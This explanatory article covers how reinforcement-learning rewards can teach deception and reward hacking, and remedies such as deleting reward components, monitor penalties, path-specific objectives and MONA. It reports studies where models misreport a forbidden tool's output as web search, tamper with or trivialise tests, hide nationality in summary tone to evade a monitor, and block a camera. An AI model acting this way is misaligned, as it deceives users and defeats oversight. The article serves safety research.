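# Removing reward components to suppress deception and other unwanted strategies in reinforcement learning, and what it costs in performance

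## How a reward can teach deception, and the ways to stop it

Reinforcement learning trains computer programs by trial and error. The program, or agent, acts in an environment and receives a number, the reward, that rates how well it did. Over many attempts, it learns to favour behaviour that brings higher rewards. The method produced programs that beat champions at Go and poker, and it is now a routine stage in training language models.

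An agent can also learn behaviour that nobody wanted. It may cheat at its task, flatter the person who rates it, or mislead that person about what it did. Often this happens because part of the reward reinforces the behaviour. An obvious response is to find and remove that part, and researchers and companies have tried this on agents ranging from card-playing programs to commercial chatbots. But the same part of the reward may also reinforce behaviour that people want.

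### Agents, policies and returns

Keane, Keyser and Kedziora (2025), in *Strategy Masking*, a paper on suppressing lies in a card game, give the usual formal description. At each step the agent is in a state s and takes an action a, which leads with some probability to a new state. A reward function assigns a number to that step. The agent's policy, written π(a|s), is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Training adjusts the policy to make the return as large as possible. The return is the sum of the rewards over a whole episode:

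r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ, usually between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to later rewards. For a language model, the state is the conversation so far and the action is the text it produces next. The reward for that text often comes from a reward model, a second model that developers train to predict human or other judgements.

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of anecdotes about unexpected AI behaviour, illustrates the scheme with a cleaning robot. The robot might receive a positive reward for bringing a mug closer to the sink and a negative one for breaking it. Its owners want a clean house with everything where it belongs, but if the reward measures only visible clutter, the robot can score well by hiding things under tables and in the wrong cabinets. Earning high reward without achieving what the designers wanted is called reward hacking.

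Deception is intentionally causing another party to hold a false belief that the deceiver does not share. The survey *AI Deception* (2025) defines it by its effects, without requiring intention. Under this definition, a signal is deceptive when the receiver forms a belief that conflicts with the signaller's own and acts reasonably on it, to the signaller's actual or potential benefit. That benefit, which can be reward during training, distinguishes deception from hallucination, in which a model produces false statements without gaining anything from the listener's response.

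### A reward made of several parts

Designers rarely care about only one thing. OpenAI describes the "goodness" of a language model's response as a mixture of correctness, completeness, honesty, style and more. Training needs a single number, and the simplest way to get one is a weighted sum:

R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

Each r is a reward component and each w is its weight. Keane and colleagues keep the components in a list and multiply each one by its weight from a second list, the "strategy mask". A weight of 1 keeps a component, a weight of 0 suppresses it, and a negative weight turns it into a punishment. In their card game, four components reward winning, successful challenges, successful lies and baiting an opponent into a mistaken challenge. They can switch off the reward for lying because it is a separate component.

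Most rewards are less convenient. No sensible designer of a customer-service assistant includes a component for lying, yet the assistant may learn to lie anyway, because training compares strategies by their totals. Strategy A comes out ahead of strategy B whenever

w₁[r₁(A) − r₁(B)] + … + wₙ[rₙ(A) − rₙ(B)] > 0.

A deceptive strategy can therefore score worse than an honest one on nearly every reward component and still earn a higher total reward, if it scores much better on one.

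Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, tested three small language models that answered questions by searching for information. The models also had access to a forbidden tool that supplied the correct answers. Before training, they used it on fewer than 1 per cent of questions. After training that rewarded only correct answers, they used it on at least 99.7 per cent, and the share of questions they answered correctly without it fell to zero. In roughly 5 to 15 per cent of cases they also presented the tool's output as the result of an ordinary web search, although the training did not reward them for misstating the source.

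Such a strategy often increases the agent's reward because the evaluator's view is limited. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) gives an example in which an agent must install software. It can use an ordinary command that logs successes and failures, or one that suppresses error messages, so that a failed installation leaves the log blank. The true reward penalizes hiding a failure, but the human evaluator sees only the log. Under some assumptions about how the evaluator interprets a blank log, training on human feedback selects the command that hides failures, even though the policy with the highest true reward uses the ordinary one.

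### Three strategies with invented numbers

Suppose an assistant repairs software faults, and its reward is the sum of two components, each with a weight of 1. The task component measures how well the repair works, and the approval component is the user's rating. The assistant has three strategies. With plain honesty, it does the repair and reports the result in one line, including anything that failed. With honest explanation, it spends some effort on making the result clear, which makes the repair slightly worse but earns a better rating. With deception, it does less of the work and tells the user that everything succeeded. All the numbers are invented.

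| Strategy | Task | Approval | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain honesty | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| Honest explanation | 5.5 | 4 | 9.5 |
| Deception | 5 | 6 | 11 |

Deception has the worst task score but the highest total reward, so training favours it. Both components look harmless, since one rewards working repairs and the other satisfied users. But because the user holds a false belief, lying is the easiest way to satisfy them.

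With these numbers, reducing the weight on approval without removing it never makes honest explanation the single best strategy. At a weight of 0.25, all three strategies total 6.5. Any higher weight favours deception, and any lower weight favours plain honesty. Other numbers could leave a range of weights in which honest explanation wins, but a lower weight would still reduce the value of approval earned through honest work as well as approval earned through lies.

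Comparing totals shows which strategy the reward favors, but training doesn't always produce that strategy, because the agent has to come across it first. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) trained eight language models on arithmetic puzzles that the models could also pass by tampering with the test, and only two learned to tamper. *AI Deception* likewise treats incentive as one of three conditions for deception, along with the capability to deceive and a situation that triggers it.

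A model can also settle on a strategy that is not the best available. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) rewarded a medical chatbot with 1.0 for matching a physician's answer and 0.5 for agreeing with a patient's wrong suggestion. The model learned to agree with patients, although correct answers earned more reward. This may be partly because agreeing requires no medical knowledge. Half of the patients' suggestions were right, so a model that always agreed would average 0.75. A model relying on its own knowledge would have to be right about three times in four to match that.

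### Removal

Removal is any change that stops a reward component, or one route to it, from influencing training. In the example, deleting approval leaves only the task scores of 6, 5.5 and 5. Plain honesty now has the highest score, and it earns 8 under the original reward.

Removing the approval reward eliminates the deception, but it also removes the agent's incentive to tell users clearly what happened, because approval was the only component that rewarded this. The main advantage of removal is that it requires neither a monitor nor knowledge of which answers are lies. Its drawback is that it doesn't distinguish good uses of a component from bad ones. A path-specific objective tries to be more selective by counting only the reward that an action earns through permitted causal routes.

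In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) reconstruct a language model's reward as a weighted sum of features, which they sort into a clean part and a hacking part. Removing the hacking part then means optimising the clean part alone. How well this works depends on the sorting, since a feature that supports both good and bad behaviour has to go in one part or the other.

### Penalties and screening

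A penalty is a negative reward given when an unwanted act is detected. A penalty of 3 on every deception reduces deception's total reward from 11 to 8, so honest explanation now has the highest total, at 9.5. That total still includes the approval reward, which removal would have eliminated.

This differs from giving approval a negative weight. One formula from Beigi and colleagues subtracts a multiple of the hacking part from the clean part. If approval were the hacking part in the invented example, subtracting it at full weight would give totals of 4, 1.5 and −1, and plain honesty would again score highest. Honest explanation scores highest only if the penalty applies to the lie and the reward for approval stays unchanged.

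A monitor therefore has to detect the lie. Monitors are programs, probes or models that flag unwanted behaviour during training, and none catches everything. If a monitor catches a share p of deceptions and each one caught incurs a penalty d, deception earns 11 − pd on average, which is below 9.5 only when pd exceeds 1.5. A penalty of 3 works if the monitor catches more than half of the deceptions. If it catches two in five, deception still earns 9.8 on average and the agent learns to deceive.

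Li and colleagues prove a more general condition. They distinguish the observed return, based on what the evaluator can see, from the true return, based on everything that happened, and call the difference the evaluation error. They assume that a verifier checks the monitor's claims perfectly and that some honest policy has the highest true return. Under these assumptions, the agent will be honest if the expected penalty for a dishonest policy is greater than the difference between its evaluation error and the honest policy's.

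Suppose that a fully informed user would rate the deception at 1 instead of 6. Its observed return is 11 and its true return is 6, so its evaluation error is 5. Honest explanation has an observed and true return of 9.5. The theorem's condition is an expected penalty above 5, although anything above 1.5 would be enough. The condition is stricter than necessary because it ignores the 3.5 points of true return lost through deception. Designers will seldom know either figure, because they cannot see the true return.

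A larger d can make up for a smaller p, but only up to a point, because the monitor can also penalize honest behavior by mistake. Suppose the monitor wrongly flags one honest explanation in ten and never flags a one-line report. A penalty of 20 then takes an average of 2 points from honest explanation, leaving it at 7.5, below the 8 for plain honesty. Wong and colleagues allow for both kinds of error in a coding task. Under a simulated monitor that was right nine times in ten, cheating had an expected reward of 0.8, compared with about 1.25 for an honest attempt.

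The share p can also change during training. An agent that tries many wordings will sometimes produce a lie that the monitor misses, and it receives the full reward for that lie. Li and colleagues saw this effect with a fixed monitor, where deception first declined and then rose sharply. In the invented example, the penalty is 3, so a monitor that starts by catching 80 per cent of deceptions imposes an average penalty of 2.4, which is more than enough to deter lying. If the agent's wording brings the rate down to 40 per cent, the average penalty falls to 1.2 and lying again earns more reward than honesty.

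Screening leaves flagged samples out of the training update, so they are neither rewarded nor punished. With a perfect monitor, the agent never learns from a deception, and honest explanation is the highest-scoring behaviour left. If the monitor misses some deceptions, those still score 11, and each one trains the policy to deceive more. Screening slows this learning but does not reverse it. However, it also gives the agent less information about what the monitor flags, which makes evasion harder to learn.

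### Constraints, shaping and redesign

A constraint limits how often or how much something unwanted may happen, and the agent maximises reward within that limit. Suppose deception earns a reward of 11, honest explanation earns 9.5, and deception is allowed in at most 10 per cent of cases. The best permitted policy deceives in exactly 10 per cent of cases and explains honestly in the other 90 per cent, for an average reward of 0.1 × 11 + 0.9 × 9.5 = 9.65.

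That is 0.15 more than honest explanation alone earns, and the whole difference comes from permitted lying. A constraint suits harms that people can tolerate in small amounts, and the designers have to decide whether deception is one of them. The limit also applies only to deceptions that the monitor detects. If it misses half of them, a 10 per cent limit on detected cases allows an actual rate of 20 per cent, and the mixture is worth 9.8. Training methods commonly enforce a constraint through a penalty that grows while the agent exceeds the limit and shrinks otherwise.

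Reward shaping adds extra reward to guide learning toward the task. The designers might add 2 points for answers that show the test results behind a claimed repair. If only honest explanation includes these results, its total rises to 11.5, which beats deception's 11. If the agent can invent test results, deception also earns the bonus and leads by 13 to 11.5. One family of shaping rewards provably leaves the best policy unchanged, so it can speed up learning but cannot remove an incentive to lie.

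Reward redesign changes what the reward measures or what the evaluator sees, so that the unwanted strategy no longer scores well. If the evaluator checks the assistant's claims before rating them, and deception's approval falls from 6 to 1, its total reward falls to 6, below the 9.5 for honest explanation. Approval stays in the reward but is much harder to win by lying. The evaluator doesn't have to check every answer. Checking a random share c of the answers reduces deception's average reward to 11 − 5c, which is below 9.5 when c exceeds 0.3. The calculation is the same as for the penalty, except that a lower rating replaces the fine.

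OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* describes another way to change what the evaluator sees. OpenAI trains the model to produce a second output, separate from its main answer, in which it admits to any undesirable behaviour.

### Three measures of cost

A performance loss is a worse result on a stated measure than a stated baseline. The simplest measure is the original reward, since designers already record it. The second is true task performance, or how well the agent does what the designers wanted. The third is the extra effort that training takes.

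The first two can move in opposite directions. The table below gives three scores for each outcome of the invented example. The last column replaces the user's rating of a deception with 1, the rating a fully informed user would give.

| Remedy | Strategy learned | Original reward | Task score | Total with informed approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Deception | 11 | 5 | 6 |
| Approval deleted | Plain honesty | 8 | 6 | 8 |
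| Penalty that works | Honest explanation | 9.5 | 5.5 | 9.5 |
| Limit of 10 per cent | Mixture | 9.65 | 5.45 | 9.15 |
| Claims checked | Honest explanation | 9.5 | 5.5 | 9.5 |

Deleting the approval component lowers the original reward from 11 to 8. But the task score and the rating an informed user would give each rise by 1 point, so the total with informed approval rises from 6 to 8. The unwanted strategy earned part of its original 11 points by misleading the user, and losing that part harms nobody. Reporting only the fall from 11 to 8 would count the gains from deception as performance. Removal does lose some real performance compared with two of the other remedies, because it leads to plain honesty, which is worth 1.5 points less than the honest explanation they produced.

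In Khalifa and colleagues' arithmetic puzzles, the proxy reward and the true reward can both be measured exactly. The proxy reward is 1 when an answer passes the test and 0 otherwise. The true reward is 1 only when the arithmetic is right, and an answer that earns the first without the second is a hack. One model imitated a set of examples, about 1.2 per cent of which were hacks, and then trained on the proxy reward. By the end, more than 96 per cent of its answers were hacks, so its average proxy reward was close to 1 and its average true reward could not have been above 0.04. When the experimenters deleted the hacks from the examples beforehand, hacking stayed near zero and the true reward reached about 0.78, although the proxy reward was lower than the hacking model's.

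Some falls in proxy reward do reflect real losses, however. When the same experimenters strictly instructed the agent not to alter the tests, hacking dropped, but true reward fell to zero. Penalties of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 for a detected hack also reduced hacking, but they let true reward recover and keep improving. The fall in proxy reward looks similar in both cases, so a study that measures only proxy reward cannot show whether a remedy has damaged the agent.

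The third drawback is the checking required, which varies by method. Khalifa and colleagues needed an exact test of correctness to clean their examples, but only once, before training. Their penalty required a check on every answer throughout training, but a simple file comparison was enough because every hack involved editing a file. Rewarding true success directly would have required the exact test on every answer. Free-form language has no such simple check, so Li and colleagues trained a second model alongside the agent as a monitor and used a third to verify what it flagged, although a monitor with 3 billion parameters was adequate for an agent with 8 billion. Deleting a reward component requires none of these checks, but it does require knowing which component to delete. Finding that out can be most of the work when the reward comes from a learned model with no labelled parts.

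## Cutting the route through which manipulation pays

Deleting a reward component is easiest when the unwanted behaviour has its own component, as lying does in Keane and colleagues' card game, but manipulation usually doesn't. For example, a system that recommends articles may receive a reward of 1 for every click. This reward doesn't directly include readers' tastes, but readers with predictable tastes click more often, so the system gains by making their tastes more predictable. Deleting the click reward would remove this incentive but also leave the system with nothing to learn from.

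In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) proposed keeping the click reward during training but ignoring any part of it that the agent earns by influencing the readers' tastes.

### Delicate states

The method first divides the environment into a delicate state, z, which the agent should not use as a means to an end, and a robust state, s, which is everything else. A state is delicate if it is both subtle, meaning that designers find it hard to specify a reward for it, and manipulable, meaning that deliberate attempts to influence it can easily do harm. A person's political beliefs may be an example.

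A state can be subtle for several reasons. There may be no defensible way to rank its possible values. Few people, for example, would want a company to write down which political views its users ought to hold. In other cases a ranking exists, but designers don't trust themselves to describe it. The law may also forbid acting on a ranking, since deliberately moving the price of an asset can be market manipulation. Finally, some penalties are unenforceable. If z is the code that calculates the reward, an agent that alters the code can also remove the penalty for altering it.

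Farquhar, Carey and Everitt want to remove the agent's incentive to change z. Leaving z out of the reward formula is not enough, since the click reward already omits it. They do not require the agent to hold z constant, so z may still change as a side effect of actions it takes for other reasons.

### Finding the routes on a diagram

Researchers look for the incentive to manipulate by drawing a causal influence diagram. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) introduces these diagrams with the example of a system that recommends how many calories a person should eat. The recommendation is a decision node, and the person's fitness, which the system maximises, is a utility node. The other nodes represent facts about the world, namely the person's physical activity and the step count on a fitness tracker. Arrows run from cause to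 effect, so physical activity has one arrow to fitness and another to the step count. A dotted arrow from the step count to the recommendation means that the system has the step count as an input when it makes the recommendation.

An agent has an instrumental control incentive on a variable X if controlling X is a tool for gaining utility. The definition comes from *Agent Incentives* (2021). Take an optimal policy and the utility it can expect, given what the agent knows. Then suppose that X alone responds as if the agent had taken some other action a, while everything else responds to the action it really took. The incentive exists if this changes the expected utility:

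E[utility, with X as it would be under a] ≠ E[utility]

The graphical test is simpler. A diagram allows an instrumental control incentive on X exactly when it has a directed path

decision → X → utility.

The incentive can exist only if there is such a path. Even then, whether it exists depends on the size of the effects. In the calorie example, no arrow leads from the recommendation to physical activity, so the system has no such incentive to change how active people are.

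A content recommender can affect clicks by changing the reader's opinions. *Agent Incentives* breaks this causal path by changing the utility node, so that the agent is rewarded for the clicks a model predicts from the reader's original opinions. The agent then gains nothing by changing those opinions, but it still has a reason to recommend articles the reader would want.

Deception is intentional, so the difference between an intention and a control incentive matters here. According to *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024), intention concerns an agent's reasons for choosing its policy, while a control incentive concerns whether an optimal policy would benefit from controlling a variable. However, the two share graphical criteria. An agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if that outcome helps it gain utility, so cutting the path rules out both.

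### The path-specific objective, step by step

The path-specific objective extends this idea to agents that act many times, in environments where the delicate and robust states keep influencing each other. It scores an action in four steps:

1. Choose a default action, ā, as the standard of comparison, and a policy, π, for the agent's later steps.
2. Estimate how the delicate state would have evolved if the agent had taken ā. Call the result z̄.
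3. Take a candidate action, a, and calculate the return it would bring. Let a affect the robust state as usual, but use z̄ wherever the calculation needs the delicate state.
4. Do the same for the other actions, and train the agent to prefer the one with the highest score.

Strictly, the path-specific effect of a is this score minus the return under the default action. Subtracting the same amount from every score does not change their order, so the subtraction is unnecessary in training.

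The incentive disappears because z̄ is the same whichever action the agent considers. In the diagram, the substitution deletes the arrows from actions and robust states to later delicate states. This leaves no path from the action to z, so by the graphical test, the agent has no incentive to control z.

This holds only if z̄ does not depend on a, even indirectly. An estimate that used tomorrow's audience to predict tomorrow's tastes would restore the incentive, because today's recommendation affects who visits tomorrow. The estimate also should not depend on the policy being trained. Otherwise the objective would shift as the agent learned, and the standard convergence guarantees would no longer apply.

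Farquhar, Carey and Everitt suggest three ways to produce z̄, which they call baselines.

| Baseline | Source of the substituted state | Suitable when |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | A simulation of how z would evolve under a trusted default policy | Designers can simulate the whole system |
| State | A rule for how z changes from one step to the next | Designers know how z tends to evolve naturally |
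| Fixed | The value of z when the agent makes its decision | z would change little anyway |

They regard the policy baseline as the most principled and the other two as approximations. Using z's actual evolution under the agent's own policy instead would recover ordinary reinforcement learning.

In the invented example of the repair assistant, this method can favor the same strategy as deleting approval. Suppose that the user's belief about the repair is the delicate state, that approval depends only on this belief, and that the default action is the plain one-line report. Every strategy then receives the approval that the plain report would have received, which is 2. The totals become 8 for plain honesty, 7.5 for honest explanation and 7 for deception. Plain honesty wins, as it did when the designers deleted approval, because a clear explanation and a lie both gain approval by changing what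 the user believes. The method is more selective than deletion only when actions can also affect the reward without going through the delicate state. For example, if users also gave approval for fast work, the method would keep that part of the approval, whereas deletion would remove it.

### The ice-cream example

In the simplest test in the 2022 paper, an agent is rewarded for reaching an ice cream before it melts. A long path earns a reward of 1, because the ice cream has partly melted by the time the agent arrives. A short path earns 10, but a person is standing on it, and trying the path while they are there achieves nothing. The agent can push the person into the river, which earns nothing in itself but opens the short path.

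The person's position is the delicate state. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river, takes the short path and earns 10. The designers cannot delete a reward for pushing, because only the ice cream earns reward.

The path-specific agent uses the fixed baseline, so it calculates the reward for every action as if the person were still on the path. By this calculation the short path yields no reward, even after a push, so the agent takes the long path and earns 1.

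Farquhar, Carey and Everitt also score both agents on an "oracle" reward, which deducts 11 for the push and which the designers are assumed not to have during training.

| Agent | What it does | Original reward | Oracle reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Pushes, then takes the short path | 10 | −1 |
| Path-specific | Takes the long path | 1 | 1 |
| Path-specific, with random actions | Mostly takes the long path, but takes the short path after an accidental push | 1.43 | 0.9 |

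The method loses 9 of the 10 points on the original reward. It gains 2 points on the oracle reward, because the ordinary agent's extra points came from the push.

The third agent has a 10 per cent chance of acting at random at each step, so it sometimes pushes the person by accident. After a push, the fixed baseline uses the person's current position, which is now the river, so the short path becomes worth 10 and the agent takes it. These accidents raise the agent's average original reward from 1 to 1.43 and lower its average oracle reward to 0.9. Each push adds 11 points to the difference between the two rewards, so the average gap of 0.53 implies an accidental push in about one episode out of twenty.

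Refusing the short path after an accident would not undo the push, even though taking it may look callous. An agent that took the long path anyway would score 1 − 11 = −10 on the oracle reward, instead of 10 − 11 = −1. The path-specific agent adapts to changes in the delicate state but has no incentive to cause them.

The example shows that the arithmetic works, but not that anybody needs the method, since a penalty for pushing people into rivers would have worked just as well. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt concede this, and intend path-specific objectives for states where nobody can write down the right penalty.

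### Preference drift in a simulated recommender

Their second experiment has such a state. It uses a simulation that Krueger, Maharaj and Leike published in 2020, with 10 types of user and 10 types of article. A small neural network chooses an article type for each user it meets, and receives a reward of 1 if the user clicks. Users who click become more loyal, so they visit more often. All users become slightly more interested in whatever they see.

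Gradient descent trains the networks to predict what users will click on, and every 10 steps the best-scoring networks in a population replace the worst. This selection favours networks whose earlier recommendations have made users easier to predict. Over time, an ordinary network attracts predictable users to the platform and makes their tastes even more predictable.

The experimenters treated tastes as delicate and loyalty as robust, reasoning that a platform may fairly earn loyalty through good service. They then calculated the selection scores using substitute tastes from one of three baselines. The fixed baseline used each user's original tastes. The policy baseline simulated how tastes would have changed under random recommendations, and the state baseline assumed that each user's favourite topic became slightly more attractive at every step.

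Across 100 random seeds, all three versions reduced the drift in tastes compared with unmodified training, and the policy baseline did marginally better than the others. Accuracy in predicting clicks did not fall meaningfully. Loyalty changed about as much as before, as the designers intended, and training took less than 15 per cent longer.

Krueger and colleagues had proposed a different remedy, which moves the networks between separate groups of users so that no network benefits from the tastes it has shaped. At first this produced less drift. But the constant switching also acted as regularisation, which helps networks generalise, and their predictions became more accurate, which eventually led to more drift.

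The same mechanism limits the path-specific objective. Even a random policy caused some drift, because users in the simulation always become more interested in what they see. An accurate recommender keeps showing each user their favourite topics, which strengthens those tastes whether or not the recommender is rewarded for strengthening them. The experiment therefore removed the part of the drift that selection had encouraged and left the part that comes from recommending well. It does not show how much of the remaining drift is harmful, because the simulation had no oracle reward for tastes.

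### Whether the cut is computable and safe

One objection is that nobody can measure the quantity the agent is supposed to maximise. Suppose a recommendation changes who visits the platform tomorrow. Those visitors affect the number of clicks, which is a permitted route, and how tastes develop, which is a forbidden one. The path-specific objective combines the clicks of the changed audience with the tastes that would have developed under the unchanged audience. A real trial has only one audience, so it cannot produce this combination. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt acknowledge that experiments cannot identify these path-specific effects, except for effects within a single time step.

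Their answer is that designers can run a simulated world twice with the same random events and combine the results. Outside simulations, designers have to rely on approximations, some of which will be inaccurate. But all the suggested approximations remove the incentive to manipulate, because none of them lets the agent's action influence z̄. An inaccurate estimate can make the agent worse at its task, but it doesn't give the agent a reason to manipulate anyone. This is a good reply about the incentive, but designers still have to observe human tastes or beliefs and build a simulation of them.

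Another objection is that an agent with no motive to change the delicate state may still change it. Removing the motive therefore makes the agent safe only if the state is stable, meaning that unmotivated actions are unlikely to damage it. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt compare such a state to files on a website that makes users type a phrase before deleting them, which prevents accidental deletion but does not stop an intruder. Their method suits states like this, which can withstand careless actions but not deliberate attack.

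The recommender simulation fails this condition, and real recommenders might fail it too. Suppose the articles a person finds most interesting also happen to radicalise them. A system that only tries to offer interesting articles will radicalise that person, even though it gains nothing from the change.

In reply, the paper says that stability is a reasonable assumption for some states, such as a reward function that runs on isolated hardware, or beliefs that already withstand pressure from many directions, as political preferences may. The second example is weaker, since beliefs that survive many competing influences might not survive one system that selects most of what a person reads. The paper also accepts that designers can demonstrate instability with an example but have no clear way to prove stability. Several earlier methods are special cases of the path-specific objective and so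 depend on the same assumption, although their inventors had not said so.

Designers must also draw the right diagram and decide which states are delicate, which is partly an ethical decision. The agent keeps its incentive to exploit any state they overlook. The next step was to cut a route without requiring designers to identify the states along it.

### MONA: cutting the link between steps

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind took this step in 2025 with *MONA* (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval). They divide reward hacking into two kinds. In single-step hacking, one undesired action earns a high reward by itself. Multi-step hacking requires at least two steps, none of which is enough alone. For instance, an agent might first disable a sensor and later exploit the gap.

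Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages such plans because each action earns credit for the rest of the return:

r(s, a) + expected later rewards.

MONA deletes the second term and puts an overseer's judgement in its place:

rᴵ(s, a) + rᴬ(s, a)

The first term is the immediate reward, and the second is approval, the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for later steps. Training is myopic because later outcomes never affect the reward for earlier actions. The agent can still learn long plans, but only those whose steps each look promising to the overseer.

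The graphical test shows that under ordinary training, the agent can have a control incentive on the current state and on every later state and reward. Under MONA, it can have one only on the current state, the immediate reward and the current approval. So the agent has no reason to disable the sensor now to gain reward later, even if the overseer would never notice.

An agent trained with MONA still has a reason to mislead the overseer to win approval, since approval arrives within the same step. Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA cannot cure sycophancy, in which a chatbot tells users what they want to hear, because a flattering reply is a single-step hack. MONA therefore stops only lies meant to bring a gain in a later step.

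### Three environments

In the first environment, a language model receives a programming problem, writes 10 tests for it and then writes code to pass them. A second model scores whether the tests are valid and correct, but not whether they cover the problem. The first model also earns reward according to the share of tests its code passes, so it can cheat by writing tests that are correct but trivial.

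With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write tests that were easy to pass. After about 500 training steps, when asked to sort a list, it wrote the same test 10 times, using a list that was already sorted, and its code returned the list unchanged. Later in training, it wrote code that returned a constant. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on separate, well-made tests. The MONA version's tests and code were scored in exactly the same way, but the test-writing step earned no reward when the code later passed, so the model kept writing varied tests. Across 10 random seeds for each method, MONA had lower measured reward but did better on the separate tests.

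Both versions were prompted to act as a "bad programmer" because the underlying model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, was already too good at such problems for training to improve it. Farquhar and colleagues believe this instruction affected learning in subtle ways, so the comparison is better evidence about the incentives than about how often a normal coding assistant would cheat.

The second environment involves deception more directly. The model reads a loan application, summarises it without the applicant's nationality, and then accepts or rejects it on the basis of the summary alone. A monitor penalises any mention of nationality. In the invented data, all the applicants whom the model should accept are Welsh and all those it should reject are English, while an applicant's cash flow predicts the right answer only 70 per cent of the time. Each correct decision earns 1 and each wrong one costs 1. A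 model that ignores nationality can therefore average at most

0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4,

and a model that uses it can reach 1.

The ordinary agent scored well above 0.4, while the monitor's penalties stayed below 0.002 on a scale up to 1. The agent had learned to encode nationality in the tone of the summary. When the experimenters changed only "Welsh" to "English" in an application, the summary described the same finances more negatively. MONA scored roughly 0.4, and swapping nationalities did not affect its decisions. Its reward was much lower than the ordinary agent's, but the entire difference came from information that the model was supposed to ignore.

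In one run, the experimenters accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's score, so the ordinary agent earned reward for mentioning nationality. It still hid nationality in the tone of its summaries, so the penalty may not be what taught the agent to hide what it was doing. Farquhar and colleagues suspect that the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before this training began, and that this reluctance shaped which strategies it tried. Deleting the penalty would probably not have made the agent more open.

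The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a 4 × 4 grid with two boxes and a hole. The agent earns 1 for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 per step. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box entering the hole, so an honest agent scores once, but an agent that first blocks the camera with a box can score twice. The overseer's approval comes from a policy that already solves the task as intended.

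Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, calculated the rates from the DeepMind team's released results. The ordinary agent hacked in 91.5 per cent of cases and behaved as intended in 7.7 per cent, while the MONA agent hacked in 0.0 per cent and behaved as intended in 99.9 per cent. In a further test, Farquhar and colleagues began with an agent that always blocked the camera, and training with MONA removed the behaviour. So MONA both steers an agent away from discovering the hack and stops rewarding a hack that the agent already knows.

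A fourth environment gave no clear result because ordinary training produced no stable hack for MONA to prevent. Two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and the experimenters expected ordinary training to teach them to collude. The agents tried several ways of sharing information but settled into normal competitive bidding, as they did under MONA.

### What the overseer may know

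MONA works only if approval does not depend on what actually happens after the action. Farquhar and colleagues tested this in the loan environment by having a frozen copy of a model make the decision from each summary, then using the success of that decision as approval for the summary. The agent soon learned to hide nationality in the tone again, because the frozen model used that signal in its decisions. Training was still short-sighted, but the reward for writing a summary now depended on the outcome of the later decision.

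Approval can come from a range of sources between these two cases. An overseer who asks "would this help me to finish the task myself?" gives the safest and most restrictive approval, since the agent learns nothing that the overseer could not carry out. An overseer who asks whether the action looks useful to a capable agent allows more, because people can recognise good plans that they could not have made. Further along the range, an overseer might consult a prediction market, where traders could spot the hidden nationality and predict a high reward without saying why. At the far end, the overseer watches the whole episode and approves whatever earned reward, which is ordinary reinforcement learning. Farquhar and colleagues expect safety to fall and measured reward to rise along this range, but they left the study of it to others.

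Choosing the length of the planning horizon involves a similar trade-off. In Camera Dropbox, an agent that optimised over more steps solved the task more reliably, especially when the approval was noisy, but it also blocked the camera more often. For some levels of noise, an intermediate horizon allowed the agent to do well without hacking. Longer horizons remained safe when blocking the camera required more boxes. Designers will not usually know how many steps the shortest hack takes, so they would have to choose a short horizon to be safe.

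### What MONA gives up

The most serious drawback of MONA is that it can lose good strategies the overseer doesn't understand. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played Move 37 against the champion Lee Sedol, which looked like a blunder to experts but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would not have approved the move in advance, so MONA would have struggled to find it. Go has a perfect reward, winning, so losing such moves would have brought no benefit. Where the reward is flawed, a strategy nobody understands might be a brilliant idea or a hack, and MONA gives up both.

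How much performance MONA loses depends on the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if approval equals the future reward that an optimal policy would collect, MONA finds an optimal policy. If approval is based on an expert's policy instead, MONA does at least as well as the expert. Both results assume perfect optimisation and an overseer who can state these values exactly. They show that short-sighted training does not inherently reduce performance, and that the loss comes from gaps in the overseer's foresight.

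There is no proof that MONA always prevents multi-step hacks. An agent might take the first step of one because that step looks good by itself, and then discover that it can take the second. The paper argues that such accidents are much less dangerous than training that searches for hacks, which seems right but depends on hacks being rare. MONA also doesn't prevent single-step hacks. In the programming task, the model could still read the tests it had written and produce code that returns the expected answer for each one. Designers have to make each step small enough for an overseer to judge, which might mean very small steps if the agent is very capable.

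For these reasons, Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for 2025 systems. They advised developers to improve monitoring first and to keep MONA for cases where even rare, disguised failures would be unacceptable. MONA should also give an agent less reason to evade a monitor. An ordinary agent that sends malicious code might learn to compress the code so that a scanner misses it, but under MONA, compression would earn extra approval only if the overseer thought it useful.

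*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reaches a similar assessment. It classes MONA among methods that limit how hard a system optimises. It accepts that short-sighted training reduces performance and that a very powerful agent could still exploit the approval. It also says that nobody had tested most of these methods in frontier AI systems, and calls MONA a notable exception.

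### Replacing the perfect overseer

The near-perfect result in Camera Dropbox relied on approval from a policy that already encoded the right answer. Heath replaced that policy with two simple classifiers trained on examples of the agent's moves. One estimated the probability that a move belonged to intended behaviour, the other estimated the probability that it belonged to a hack, and the approval was the difference between the two.

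The best version never hacked, but it behaved as intended in only 11.9 per cent of cases, compared with 99.9 per cent under the original approval. In most cases it failed to complete the task.

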